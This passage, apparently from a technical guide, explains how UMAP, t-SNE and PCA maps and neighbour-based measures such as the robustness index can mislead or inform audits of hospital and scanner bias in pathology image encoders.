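The n_neighbors setting is k. McInnes and colleagues recommend values between 5 and 50. Small values show fine detail but tend to break the map into many pieces, and they can turn noise into apparent structure. When McInnes and colleagues mapped points scattered at random through a solid cube, which has no clusters, low values still produced clusters. Large values show broader patterns and average out the detail. The setting also limits how small an island can be. If a hospital supplied only ten tiles, each tile has at most nine neighbours from the same hospital, so with the default setting at least five of its 14 links lead to other hospitals.

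The metric defines which vectors count as close. The default is Euclidean distance, which is straight-line distance. A common alternative is cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The vector (3, 1) is closer to (2, 2) than to (6, 2) by Euclidean distance, but closer to (6, 2) by cosine distance because the two point in the same direction. If a brighter scanner mostly made the vectors longer, a Euclidean map might separate the scanners where a cosine map would not.

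Numbers with a large range also dominate the Euclidean distance unless the auditor standardises the vectors first. Even after standardising, every number counts equally, so a map built from neighbours would probably miss race in chest X-rays, as Sourget and colleagues' nearest-neighbour classifier mostly did.

Changing min_dist alters how close together linked points can sit on the map, but not the links themselves. With the default of 0.1, two points have a similarity of 0.9 when they are about 0.23 apart; with 0.5, they have it at about 0.54. McInnes and colleagues call the setting essentially aesthetic. A lower value makes clusters look denser and the gaps between them cleaner, even though the encoder hasn't changed.

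Initialisation sets where the points sit before the pulling and pushing start. umap-learn's *UMAP API Guide* lists a spectral layout, computed from the links, as the default and random positions as one alternative. Two groups of points with no links between them never attract each other, so where they end up relative to each other depends heavily on where they started.

The random seed controls the sampling and the neighbour search, which is approximate to save time. Without a fixed seed, every run gives a somewhat different map. Fixing the seed is meant to make the map repeatable, but *Curvature Augmented Manifold Embedding and Learning* (2024) reports that the software's results still varied. Even a repeatable map is only one of many that the same vectors could have produced. *AI-Based Prognostic Risk Stratification of Adult-Type Diffuse Glioma Patients from H&E-Stained Slides* looked for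 technical differences between brain tumour slides on a map made with 15 neighbours, a min_dist of 0.1 and the seed 42. It then measured the dyes in the slides to test whether the visible clusters reflected staining, which is stronger evidence than another look at the map. Repeating the map with several seeds and values of n_neighbors takes little work and shows which clusters persist.

Small datasets need more of this checking, because UMAP's approximations can give poor maps with fewer than about 500 cases. Maps can also change between software versions. McInnes's code now displays a warning that a future release will produce different maps because its default starting layout and optimiser will change.

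### What the local rescaling discards

UMAP assumes that the data lie evenly spread over a manifold, a possibly curved surface within the latent space. Real tiles are denser in some regions than in others, so UMAP measures distances around each tile on a separate scale, set by ρᵢ and σᵢ.

In the worked example, the neighbours lay at distances 2, 3, 4 and 5. If they lay at 20, 30, 40 and 50 instead, ρ would be 20, σ would be 16.4 and the four weights would be exactly the same, because the rescaling removes differences in density. Suppose one hospital stains its slides so consistently that its vectors form a tight cloud, while another's form a cloud ten times as wide. If both have the same number of tiles, their islands may well come out about the same size, so an auditor can't judge from island size how consistently each hospital stains its slides.

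Distances of 102, 103, 104 and 105 would also give the same weights, because subtracting ρ removes the distance from a tile to its nearest neighbour. A slide with a pen mark might resemble nothing else in the dataset, but UMAP still gives it a link of weight 1 to the slide nearest to it. The *UMAP API Guide* warns that too many such outliers can artificially connect parts of the map, and describes a setting that cuts links beyond a chosen distance. UMAP also discards how far apart whole groups are. If two hospitals have no links between them, doubling the distance between their clouds in the latent space changes no links or weights.

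An option called densMAP restores part of the lost information by adding a term that favors maps whose local density agrees with that of the latent space. On a map of handwritten digits, it shows that images of the digit 1 form an unusually dense cluster. densMAP does not make distances between clusters meaningful.

### PCA and t-SNE

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in the latent space along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that has the most remaining variation. A tile's two coordinates are its positions along these directions, so each coordinate is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, as in a linear probe. An auditor can look up the weights to see what an axis measures, whereas UMAP's axes have no such meaning. PCA also applies one scale to the whole dataset, so it keeps differences in density and separation as far as two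 directions can show them. However, it may not show differences between hospitals if they account for little of the total variation. In the toy encoder whose first number is ±3 for tumour and whose second is ±1 for stain, tumour accounts for nine times as much variation as stain if the two are unrelated. With a thousand numbers per vector, many things may vary more than stain, in which case the first two directions will not show it.

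The t-SNE method is much closer to UMAP. It centres a bell curve on each tile and sets the curve's width so that the tile has roughly a chosen number of effective neighbours, called the perplexity. This gives a similarity for every pair of tiles, scaled so that all the similarities add up to 1. On the map, the similarity between two points is 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance between them, scaled in the same way. t-SNE moves the points to make the two sets of similarities match as closely as possible. Like UMAP, it adapts to local distances, so it also loses density. UMAP is faster, partly because it doesn't need to scale similarities over the whole dataset. On 70,000 images of handwritten digits, McInnes and colleagues found that UMAP took 87 seconds and t-SNE took 1,450.

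Kobak and Linderman, cited by Damrich and Hamprecht, attribute UMAP's supposed advantage in showing the large-scale arrangement of clusters to its more informative starting layout. They found that t-SNE captures more of this arrangement when it starts from a similar layout. Their explanation fits UMAP's algorithm, which does little to control the distance between clusters once they have separated.

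### Supervised UMAP

UMAP can also take a label for each tile, and the map then reflects those labels as well as how the encoder arranges the tiles. The code multiplies the weight of every link between tiles with different labels by exp(−5), or about 0.0067. It then rescales each tile's weights so that the largest is 1 and again merges the two directions of each link.

In the worked example, suppose merging has left the weights unchanged, and the tiles at distances 2 and 4 have a different label from the central tile. Their weights fall from 1 and 0.296 to 0.0067 and 0.0020. The largest remaining weight is 0.544, and dividing all four weights by it gives the two same-label tiles weights of 1 and 0.296 and the other two 0.012 and 0.004. The tile nearest to the central tile in the latent space now attracts it about one-eightieth as often as the second-nearest tile does.

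Separation on such a map is therefore weak evidence about the encoder. If an auditor assigned tiles to two hospitals by coin toss and supplied those labels to UMAP, about half of each tile's links would cross between the groups and lose over 99% of their weight. The map would probably still separate into two groups. Supplying tissue types instead could mislead an audit in the opposite direction, by pulling together hospitals that the encoder separates.

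The target_weight setting, from 0 to 1, controls how much the labels influence the map. *Curvature Augmented Manifold Embedding and Learning* found that even at 0 the map differed from an unsupervised one, and that high values broke a smooth rolled-up sheet of points into fragments.

The umap-learn developers' tutorial, *UMAP for Supervised Dimension Reduction and Metric Learning*, shows how much labels contribute to a map of 70,000 pictures of clothing. Coats, shirts and pullovers overlap when UMAP isn't given the labels, but all ten kinds of clothing separate cleanly when it is. The tutorial describes this as expected, since the algorithm had all the class information. It then builds a supervised map from the training pictures only and adds the test pictures without their labels. Most land in the right place, but some T-shirts mix with the shirts and some pullovers with the coats. *Breast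 cancer patient characterisation and visualisation using deep learning* reports a similar result for mammograms. Supervised UMAP gave clearer groups than PCA, but some mixing remained, especially in the test set.

#### Why fmMAP needs held-out cases

In *fmMAP*, Nguyen and Ho (2026) use supervised UMAP to correct the vectors that pathology encoders produce, not just to plot them. They observed that the vectors cluster by medical centre, and they transform them to emphasise biological features and reduce other differences. Across eight encoders, this lowered the balanced accuracy of predicting the site and raised that of predicting the tissue type to more than 96% on average.

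What the 96% score means depends on which tiles the classifier was tested on. If UMAP had received the tissue types of those same tiles, it had already grouped them by the answer, and the score would be high even with a poor encoder. If the tiles came from new patients whose labels UMAP never received, the score would show that the transformation carries over to new cases. The drop in site prediction also needs to be checked on new patients, since grouping labelled tiles by tissue can hide their site without doing so for new tiles. Even then, a low site score would show only that site is hard to predict from the transformed vectors, because UMAP doesn't change the original encoder.

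For a valid test, the auditor first divides the patients into training and test sets, as for a probe. The auditor then fits supervised UMAP on the training patients' tiles, places the test patients' tiles on the finished map without labels, and scores how well the test tiles separate. It is easy to reuse the training data by mistake, as the umap-learn tutorial does in its second example, on images of galaxies, which appears to include this check. The code makes the test array another name for the training array, so the "new" galaxies on the final map are the ones that UMAP had already received with their labels.

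An auditor can also measure how well the map keeps the encoder's arrangement of the test cases. *A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods* (2026) finds each test case's 15 nearest test cases in the original space, counts how many are still among its 15 nearest on the map, and averages the proportion over all cases. If nine of the 15 remain, the case scores 0.6. A supervised map can separate the labels well and still score low, which would mean it has rearranged the neighbourhoods to fit the labels.

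Islam and Fleischer (2026) report that UMAP often places held-out points around the edges of clusters instead of among the cases they most resemble. They found less of this with parametric UMAP, which trains a neural network to compute each point's position. Test tiles may therefore appear at the edge of a cluster because of how UMAP adds new points. An auditor can check this by looking up the tiles' nearest neighbours among the original vectors.

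## Reading a map without being misled

A UMAP map uses nearest neighbours and a linear probe uses a single direction, so the two can give different results for the same vectors. Tiles from different hospitals can look thoroughly mixed on a map even when a probe identifies the hospital almost every time. They can also form separate clusters on the map even when their vectors are hardly further apart than those of tiles from the same hospital.

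### Mixed colours over a decodable variable

Suppose an encoder gives each tile 500 numbers. Within each of two hospitals, every number varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the hospitals' averages differ only in the first number, by 3. A linear rule that cuts halfway between the two averages identifies the correct hospital for 93% of tiles. It fails only when a tile's first number is more than 1.5 standard deviations from its own hospital's average in the direction of the other's.

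A map depends on the distances between tiles instead. For two tiles from the same hospital, the difference in each number has a variance of 2, so the squared distance over all 500 numbers averages 1,000. For tiles from different hospitals, it averages 1,000 + 3² = 1,009. Squared distances vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of √(500 × 8), or about 63, so the hospital's contribution of 9 is only about a seventh of that standard deviation. As a result, a tile is closer to a random tile from its own hospital than to one from the other hospital only about 55% of the time.

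The nearest neighbours are sorted by hospital slightly better, because a small shift matters more at the extreme of a distribution. With 5,000 tiles from each hospital, a little over 60% of a tile's 15 nearest neighbours come from its own hospital, compared with 50% by chance. Nearly 40% of the links therefore join tiles from different hospitals, so the map will probably show the two colours mixed, perhaps with a slight drift from one side to the other.

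If the averages differed by 10 instead of 3, nearly all the neighbours would come from the same hospital and the map should split in two. So a mixed map is evidence only against a large separation, and what counts as large depends on how much the data varies in other ways. With 2,000 numbers instead of 500, the random variation in squared distance doubles to 126, while the difference between hospitals still contributes 9.

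PCA would reveal this difference, because the first number has a total variance of 1 + 1.5² = 3.25 and every other number has a variance of 1. In a real encoder, the hospital may well stand out less.

Real scans show the same effect. In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides on five scanners and cut the same ten regions from all five scans of each slide, giving five versions of 480 pieces of tissue. They ran all 2,400 images through a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs and mapped the vectors with UMAP. Images from different scanners overlapped so heavily that a reader could have concluded there were no major differences between the scanners. When they plotted how far each image deviated from one reference scanner's version of the same tissue, the scanners separated easily.

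Pairing works because the tissue varies far more than the scanners do, and subtracting the reference removes most of what the versions share. In the 500-number example, if all the random variation came from the tissue and both hospitals scanned the same slides, each subtraction would leave exactly the difference of 3. Few archives have scans of the same slide from several scanners, but when one does, a paired comparison is much more sensitive than an ordinary map.

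Predictions can also change from scanner to scanner when the map looks well mixed. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) used five encoders to predict whether lung tumours carried a mutation in the EGFR gene, with scans of each specimen from six scanners. On their UMAP maps, four of the encoders grouped the slides by scanner, while the fifth, UNI, seemed unaffected. To measure how much the predictions varied, they divided the standard deviation of each specimen's raw scores across the scanners by the size of the mean score, then averaged the result over 224 test specimens.

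UNI's value was 0.401, in the middle of the five. H-Optimus-0, whose map did group the slides by scanner, had the lowest value, 0.324. Since the tissue was the same in every comparison, UNI's vectors must have differed between scans in ways that its map did not show. Some caution is needed with the exact values, because the ratio becomes very large for any specimen whose scores average close to zero.

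When expected groups don't appear on a map, the cause may be the links between tiles or the way the algorithm draws them. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) separate these causes by scoring the links before UMAP or t-SNE draws the map. A tile's precision is the share of its total link weight that goes to tiles with the same label, and its recall is the share of same-label tiles it links to. In the 500-number example, average precision would be a little over 0.6, so a map that accurately showed the links would have to mix the hospitals. If precision were close to 1 and the map still looked mixed, the cause would be the drawing. A probe can still succeed when precision is low, as the 93% in the example shows.

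### Clean islands from weakly separated groups

The opposite error is provable for t-SNE. Before it merges the two directions of each pair, t-SNE computes the similarity of tile j to tile i as

p(j | i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σᵢ²)

where d is distance in the latent space, σᵢ is the width of the bell curve around tile i, and the sum runs over all the other tiles. Now add the same constant C to every squared distance. The numerator and every term in the sum shrink by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. The similarities stay exactly as they were, and so does the map.

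*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses the silhouette score to measure what the map fails to show. For each tile, a is its average distance to the rest of its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The tile's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the dataset's score is the average over all tiles. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and 0 means they are not separated.

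t-SNE can draw exactly the same two islands for two datasets with very different silhouette scores. If tiles from the same hospital all lie 1 unit apart and tiles from different hospitals lie 3 units apart, the silhouette score is (3 − 1) / 3 = 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance turns 1 and 9 into 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances become 31.64 and 31.76 and the score falls to 0.004.

Bergam and colleagues prove that every clustered dataset has such impostors. For any dataset divided into groups of at least two points, and any positive fraction, there is another dataset with that fraction of the original's silhouette score and exactly the same possible final t-SNE maps at every perplexity. A map of two equal groups with a perfect score of 1 can therefore come from data with any score between 0 and 1. They also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells. The impostor's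 clusters were much weaker, but its t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from the original's.

The impostor dataset still contains groups. Adding a constant to the distances does not change their order, so each tile keeps its nearest neighbours, which in the two-hospital example all come from its own hospital. A reader can correctly conclude that both datasets contain two groups, but cannot infer from the map how strongly the groups separate.

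Even the existence of groups is less certain when all the points are nearly the same distance apart. According to a second theorem, any two maps that t-SNE can produce from the same number of points can come from datasets with almost identical distances between points. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by at most about 1%, and got strikingly different maps. They chose the changes deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. But vectors with many independent numbers are nearly equidistant. In the 500-number example, squared distances vary by only about 6% around their average.

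It is also useful that adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change a t-SNE map. Independent noise adds nearly the same amount to each one (the 1,000 in the first example), so most of its contribution has no effect on the map. When Bergam and colleagues generated two groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more and more alike as the dimensions increased, but the t-SNE map hardly changed. The variation in the noise from one squared distance to another, which was 63 in the first example, does affect the map. Groups that add much less than that to the squared distances will tend to mix.

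#### How much of this applies to UMAP

None of the theorems covers UMAP, and the paper's experiments with it reproduce only part of the pattern. On the blood cells, UMAP produced much the same clusters for the impostor as for the real data but arranged them differently, so it is only approximately insensitive to the constant.

Adding a very large constant to the squared distances should leave UMAP's clusters similar, because a tile keeps the same neighbours and only its link weights change. In the worked example, neighbours at distances 2, 3, 4 and 5 had weights of 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, which become about 1, 0.60, 0.29 and 0.11. The layout responds mainly to which tiles are linked and hardly at all to the size of the weights.

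UMAP was as unstable as t-SNE on the nearly equidistant points, but it was more robust to what Bergam and colleagues call a poison point, a point added at the average of all the data. In many dimensions, the squared distance from a point to the average is only about half the squared distance between two points, so the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. One poison point destroyed the two clusters on a t-SNE map of 400 points. A single one affected UMAP less, though several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

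Both t-SNE and UMAP understate how far outliers are from the rest of the data. In a t-SNE map of a large dataset, the gap between an outlier and the other points cannot exceed about 3.3 times the width of those points, however remote the outlier really is, and in practice the gap was seldom above 0.2 times. t-SNE usually placed outliers at the edge of a cluster, while UMAP tended to put them inside one. PCA kept them visible in the same tests, so it is better for finding outliers such as a few slides that a faulty scanner has spoiled.

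### Gaps, colours and the choice of tiles

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 136 papers from visual analytics, a field that builds interactive tools for exploring data, to see what researchers try to learn from such maps. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. Jeon and colleagues concluded from earlier evaluations that the two methods suit finding clusters, outliers and a point's neighbours. They judged PCA and a related older method better for comparing distances between points or clusters, the density of clusters, and the separation of labelled classes. Researchers often used t-SNE and UMAP for those tasks anyway, and more than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

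An auditor reading a map coloured by hospital is doing something very close to judging how well labelled classes separate. Jeon and colleagues accept that these maps show well how much classes mix, but warn that they exaggerate the distance between classes. An auditor can therefore report that two hospitals' tiles form different islands, but cannot use the width of the gap to measure bias or to decide which of two encoders is more biased. The area of an island does not measure bias either.

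This advice conflicts with Bergam and colleagues' results on outliers. Jeon and colleagues rely on a user study by Xia and colleagues, in which t-SNE and UMAP worked best for identifying outliers. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "outlier", which analysts also use for a point that doesn't clearly belong to any cluster. For points that lie far from everything else, it is safer to rely on the theorem.

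"Misuse" in this review means that the method doesn't suit the task, so a paper's conclusion may still be right. When a paper did not state its task, the reviewers had to infer it from case studies. Their interviews are more worrying for audits, because eight of the 12 practitioners had tuned the settings by hand to get maps that were easy to interpret or pleasing to look at, with well-separated groups. An auditor who did this with the points coloured by hospital would be selecting for apparent bias, and one who hoped to clear the model could just as easily select against it. Fixing the settings before colouring the map prevents both.

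*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71 papers from outside visualisation research, in biology, chemistry, physics and business, and found that misinterpretation was common there too, particularly when authors read the maps by eye.

#### Drawing order and colour

The order in which dots are drawn can make two hospitals look separate on a map even when their tiles are mixed. Suppose the tiles mix perfectly, and the map is so crowded that three dots from each hospital cover any given spot on average. If the software draws all of hospital A's dots first and then all of B's, B's colour will be on top in about 95% of the covered area, and the encoder will seem to have a large region for B alone. Drawing the dots in random order would give each hospital about half the area. Transparent dots also help, and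 plotting each hospital in a separate panel with the same axes avoids the problem altogether.

A map coloured only by hospital is open to the same confounding as a probe. Recolouring it by tissue type, scanner and patient takes a minute and often suggests a more ordinary explanation for the pattern.

#### Which tiles go on the map

Colouring by patient matters most when the map contains many tiles from few people. An encoder that only separates patients will then seem to separate hospitals, because each patient's cluster has a single colour when the map is coloured by hospital. The same problem arises when a probe is tested on tiles from patients it was trained on. Plotting one tile or one average vector per patient removes the effect, as long as there are enough patients for a usable map.

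Taking equal numbers of tiles from each combination of hospital and tissue type keeps differences in tissue mix from looking like differences between hospitals on a map, as matching does for a probe. Each hospital still needs enough tiles to form an island.

#### The All of Us genome map

A dispute about a map of human genomes shows how much colours can influence the way people read a map. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (2024) describes 245,388 genomes from an American project that aims to enrol at least a million people. One figure was a UMAP map coloured by participants' self-reported race, and it appeared to show clearly defined clusters.

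Kozlov (2024), in *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race*, reported geneticists' reactions to the figure. Ewan Birney of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory feared that many people would take such figures as support for the view that race and ethnicity align closely with genetics. Alexander Bick, who co-wrote the All of Us paper, conceded that the figure fell short of its goal but defended the analysis. Simply Statistics' *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (2024) calls the figure a particularly concerning example of the overuse of UMAP.

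Critics and defenders disagree about how much of the pattern is real. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, call the seemingly well-defined clusters an artefact of UMAP. *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program* (2025), a later analysis of the project's data, notes reports that UMAP reproduced known patterns of population structure. Shared ancestry does leave patterns in genomes, so "artefact" goes too far if it means that the groupings reflect nothing. The sharp edges and empty spaces are much less trustworthy, because UMAP can split a continuous range of ancestry into separate clusters.

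The colours added categories that the algorithm had never received. Participants' answers to a question about race depend on social convention as well as descent, but a reader who sees a cluster in a single colour will naturally treat the category and the cluster as the same thing. Maps coloured by hospital carry a similar risk when the hospital label combines differences in scanner, stain and patients.

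### Running the map again

Each run of UMAP involves chance, so an obvious check is to repeat it. Nylund and colleagues did this for 31 datasets with the default settings, making 1,000 maps of each dataset with fewer than 100,000 points and fewer maps of the larger ones. They shifted, rotated and rescaled the maps to match a reference map as closely as possible, and measured the remaining differences (the Procrustes distance).

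Some datasets gave much more stable maps than others. For a dataset of circles in three dimensions, even the number of apparent clusters changed between runs. Two analysts with the same data and settings could have counted different numbers of clusters, and an analyst who made several maps could have published the most convenient one.

To avoid depending on a single run, Nylund and colleagues align the maps and give each point its median position. On the circles, this recovered the clusters in the original data. Across the 31 datasets, the median maps scored about as well as single maps on most measures of quality. A median map is still a UMAP map, so its gaps and areas mean no more than those in a single map. It also hides how much each point moved between runs, so Nylund and colleagues suggest drawing an ellipse around each point's usual range or showing several maps side by side. A tile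 that moves between a hospital's separate cluster and the main group is poor evidence that the encoder represents that hospital's tiles differently from the rest.

Agreement between runs can also mislead. Nylund and colleagues mapped points drawn from a three-dimensional bell-shaped distribution, which has no clusters. The maps were extremely stable, and the median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to a single run, but they all showed denser and sparser regions that the distribution does not have. Any finite sample has accidental clumps, and these determine which points become neighbours. A new random seed changes how UMAP draws the links between neighbours but not the sample itself, so every run reproduces the same clumps.

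Testing for false structure requires changing the data. Nylund and colleagues add a little random noise to the vectors before each run or leave out some of the points, and take the median map. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false structure without much effect on the quality scores. With more noise, the maps preserved close neighbours less well but often preserved broad structure better. No level suits every purpose, and heavy noise could erase a real cluster of points from a small hospital.

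In an audit, leaving out whole patients makes more sense than leaving out single tiles, because one patient's tiles can form a clump by themselves. The auditor could also split the patients randomly into two halves and map each half separately. A hospital that the encoder really separates from the others should form an island in both maps, while an accidental clump in one is unlikely to recur in the other.

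### The case for using maps

Despite these failures, t-SNE is good at showing strong, real clusters. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge proofs by Arora and colleagues and by Linderman and Steinerberger that if the data form sufficiently well-separated, roughly spherical clusters, t-SNE will separate them on the map. But the impostor theorem limits what one can infer about the data from the map, and the proofs require demanding conditions. In a 2021 study that Bergam and colleagues cite, Zhirong Yang and colleagues found real datasets that had good clusters but did not meet these conditions, and t-SNE did not show the clusters faithfully even after reasonable tuning.

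In Xia and colleagues' study, participants identified clusters best with t-SNE and UMAP, but did less well with them when comparing densities or distances. A map is therefore a sensible way to find unlabelled groups, such as a batch of slides with an unusual stain, which a probe can't find without labels.

Maps have also agreed with a direct test of how well encoders work on slides from new scanners. Akebli and Della Mea (2026), in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, compared ten encoders on 583 breast cancer slides from five centres and seven scanners. They trained a small neural network on each encoder's vectors to sort patches into four tissue classes. They first mixed all the scanners in the training and test data, then held out each scanner in turn, training on the others and testing on the one held out.

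Every encoder's F1 score fell by between 13.6 and 19.5 percentage points when the scanner was new. The F1 score combines the share of a class's patches that the network finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Virchow2 had the smallest drop and the highest score, and Phikon-v2, which Sildnes and colleagues also audited, had the lowest score. With new scanners, the network misclassified 30% of non-invasive patches as invasive cancer with Phikon-v2's vectors and 14% with Virchow2's.

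Akebli and Della Mea then made UMAP maps for these two encoders. They took 418 patches for each combination of scanner and class, using the four scanners that had enough patches of every class. Phikon-v2's patches clustered clearly by scanner, while Virchow2's were more mixed, which matches the test results. Because the sample was balanced, different proportions of tissue classes are unlikely to explain the clusters, but differences in stains or patients between the centres might still contribute.

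This evidence is encouraging but limited. Akebli and Della Mea chose the two encoders because they were at opposite ends of the results, and even uninformative maps would put two encoders in the right order half the time. In Carloni and colleagues' comparison of five encoders, the only map that looked unaffected by scanner belonged to a model whose predictions varied about as much as the others'. A stronger test would have people who don't know the results rank all ten encoders by how well the scanners mix on their maps, then compare that ranking with the measured drops in performance.

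## Measuring neighbourhoods in the full representation

A probe score shows whether the hospital can be read from an encoder's vectors, but not whether hospital or tissue has more influence on which tiles lie close together. This matters for methods that rely on similarity, such as searching an archive for cases like a new one. UMAP and t-SNE maps give only a rough answer because they distort distances. An auditor can get a firmer one by computing distances between the original vectors and counting how many of each tile's nearest neighbours come from the same hospital and how many show the same tissue.

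### Silhouettes and neighbour shares

The silhouette score is near 1 when groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they are not separated. The auditor can compute it twice on the same vectors, grouping the tiles first by hospital and then by tissue type, to compare how well the tiles separate under each grouping.

In the encoder with 500 numbers per tile, the two hospitals differ by 3 in the first number and everything else varies at random. If tumour and healthy tiles also differ by 10 in the second number, and are equally common at both hospitals, the silhouette score is about 0.05 for tissue and 0.004 for hospital. Both scores are close to zero because random variation in the other numbers makes up most of the distance between any two tiles. Neither score means much alone, but comparing them shows that tissue separates the tiles about ten times as strongly as hospital does.

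*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) computes a silhouette score for each encoder's embeddings, grouped by hospital, and treats the lowest score as the best. An encoder that produced pure noise would do very well by that measure, so the score should be read alongside a measure of how well the encoder captures biology. The study reports classification performance in the same table.

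The share of same-site neighbours is easier to interpret. For each tile, the auditor finds the k nearest tiles and calculates the proportion that come from the same hospital, then averages that proportion over all tiles. In the 500-number example, the share is a little over 60% for hospital and nearly 100% for tissue, compared with 50% by chance for each. The chance level depends on the mix of tiles. If one hospital supplied 90% of them and another 10%, 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of neighbours would match by chance.

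A tile's neighbour list must exclude other tiles from the same slide. They share a hospital, a patient and usually a tissue type, so they would be its nearest neighbours regardless of what the encoder had learned about hospitals in general.

### The robustness index

The two shares have a weakness in common, which is that many neighbours match a tile in both respects. Suppose a tumour tile from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbours:

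| Neighbour | Same tissue? | Same hospital? | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | yes | yes | 5 |
| Tumour, hospital B | yes | no | 3 |
| Healthy, hospital A | no | yes | 1 |
| Healthy, hospital B | no | no | 1 |

The five tumour tiles from A could be close because of the tissue or because of the stain, and nobody can tell which. The healthy tile from B matches in neither respect. Only the other four neighbours set tissue against hospital, and the robustness index uses only neighbours of those two kinds:

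robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same class as the tile but a different centre, and OS is the number with a different class but the same centre. Here the index is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. It is 0 when all the counted neighbours share only the tile's centre, and 1 when they all share only its class. The counts are summed over all tiles before dividing. If a second tile had no SO neighbours and six OS neighbours, the index for the pair would be 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.3.

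The index originally had a different formula and scale. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, divided the number of same-class neighbours by the number of same-centre neighbours, using the 50 nearest. For the tumour tile above, that gives 8 / 6 = 1.33. They expected values between 1/4 and 4 on their data, with 1 meaning that tissue and hospital count equally.

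In the old formula, neighbours that match in both respects count in both the numerator and the denominator, so they pull the ratio towards 1. Adding 40 tumour tiles from A lowers the ratio from 1.33 to 48 / 46 = 1.04, while the new index stays at 0.75. Tiles from the same slide affect the ratio in this way, and de Jong and colleagues' dataset had ten tiles per slide.

The two formulas always agree on whether tissue or hospital dominates when applied to the same neighbours. The old score is above 1, and the new score above 0.5, exactly when SO exceeds OS. But a score of 0.8 means that hospital dominates under the old formula and that tissue dominates under the new one, so a reader has to check which formula each paper used before comparing scores.

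Of the ten encoders that de Jong and colleagues tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 0.74. Even for Virchow2, logistic regression identified which centre 96% of tiles came from.

They also examined the neighbours that led to wrong predictions. A nearest-neighbour classifier gets a cancer type wrong when too many of a tile's neighbours belong to another type. For the two cancers with slides from all five centres, about a fifth of these misleading neighbours would be expected to come from the tile's own centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from that centre.

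### PathoROB

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues introduced the new formula with PathoROB, a public benchmark for pathology encoders. They described the benchmark in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, a 2025 preprint whose final version appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026. PathoROB has four datasets with about 100,000 tiles, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, and the team applied it to 20 encoders. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, probes identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy.

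*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) recomputes the index for 20 pathology encoders, and its results show how much a probe score leaves out. The table below gives some of the figures for Camelyon, a set of 20,400 lymph-node tiles from two Dutch hospitals. The first two columns show the balanced accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers.

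| Encoder | Tumour or healthy | Hospital | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.806 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.982 | 0.965 | 0.659 |
| UNI2-h | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.515 |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.108 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.954 | 0.999 | 0.019 |
| DINOv2-B (everyday images) | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.561 |

Among neighbours that share either a tile's tissue type or its hospital, but not both, about four in five share the tissue type with Virchow2, compared with one in fifty with Phikon-v2. An auditor who saw only the hospital column would conclude that every encoder captures the hospital, and might miss this difference. DINOv2-B, which was trained on everyday images, also has a higher index than UNI or Phikon-v2, so training on pathology slides can make the hospital more prominent.

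The small differences in the hospital column are informative. Ranking the 20 pathology encoders by hospital accuracy almost exactly reversed their ranking by robustness index (a rank correlation of −0.95). Part of this correlation is expected, since both measures count the same neighbours. The differences in classifier accuracy fall within the last few points below 100%, and the index mostly spreads them over a wider range.

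#### From neighbours to errors

PathoROB has two measures besides the robustness index. The clustering score measures whether grouping the vectors without labels recovers the tissue classes or the hospitals. The average performance drop is the average percentage change in accuracy when classifiers are trained on data with increasing correlation between hospital and class, relative to training without that correlation. If accuracy is 0.90 without the correlation and falls to 0.81 and then 0.72 as the correlation grows, the changes are −10% and −20%, and the average is −15%.

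Grisi and colleagues point out that this measure treats very different failures alike. With two classes, a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 and a fall from 0.95 to 0.792 both count as −16.7%, although the first classifier has dropped to chance and the second has lost only about a third of its margin above chance. They instead divided each loss by the classifier's original margin above chance and compared the result with the robustness index. Encoders with a higher index lost less of their margin, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.92 on three datasets.

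This is good evidence that the index is related to later errors, at least when the test tiles come from hospitals in the training data. On two of the three datasets, though, the index and the classifiers used the same tiles. For a closely related measure, the correlation dropped to between 0.64 and 0.85 when the test tiles came from other hospitals. Performance on those tiles also depends on how well a classifier handles unfamiliar slides in general.

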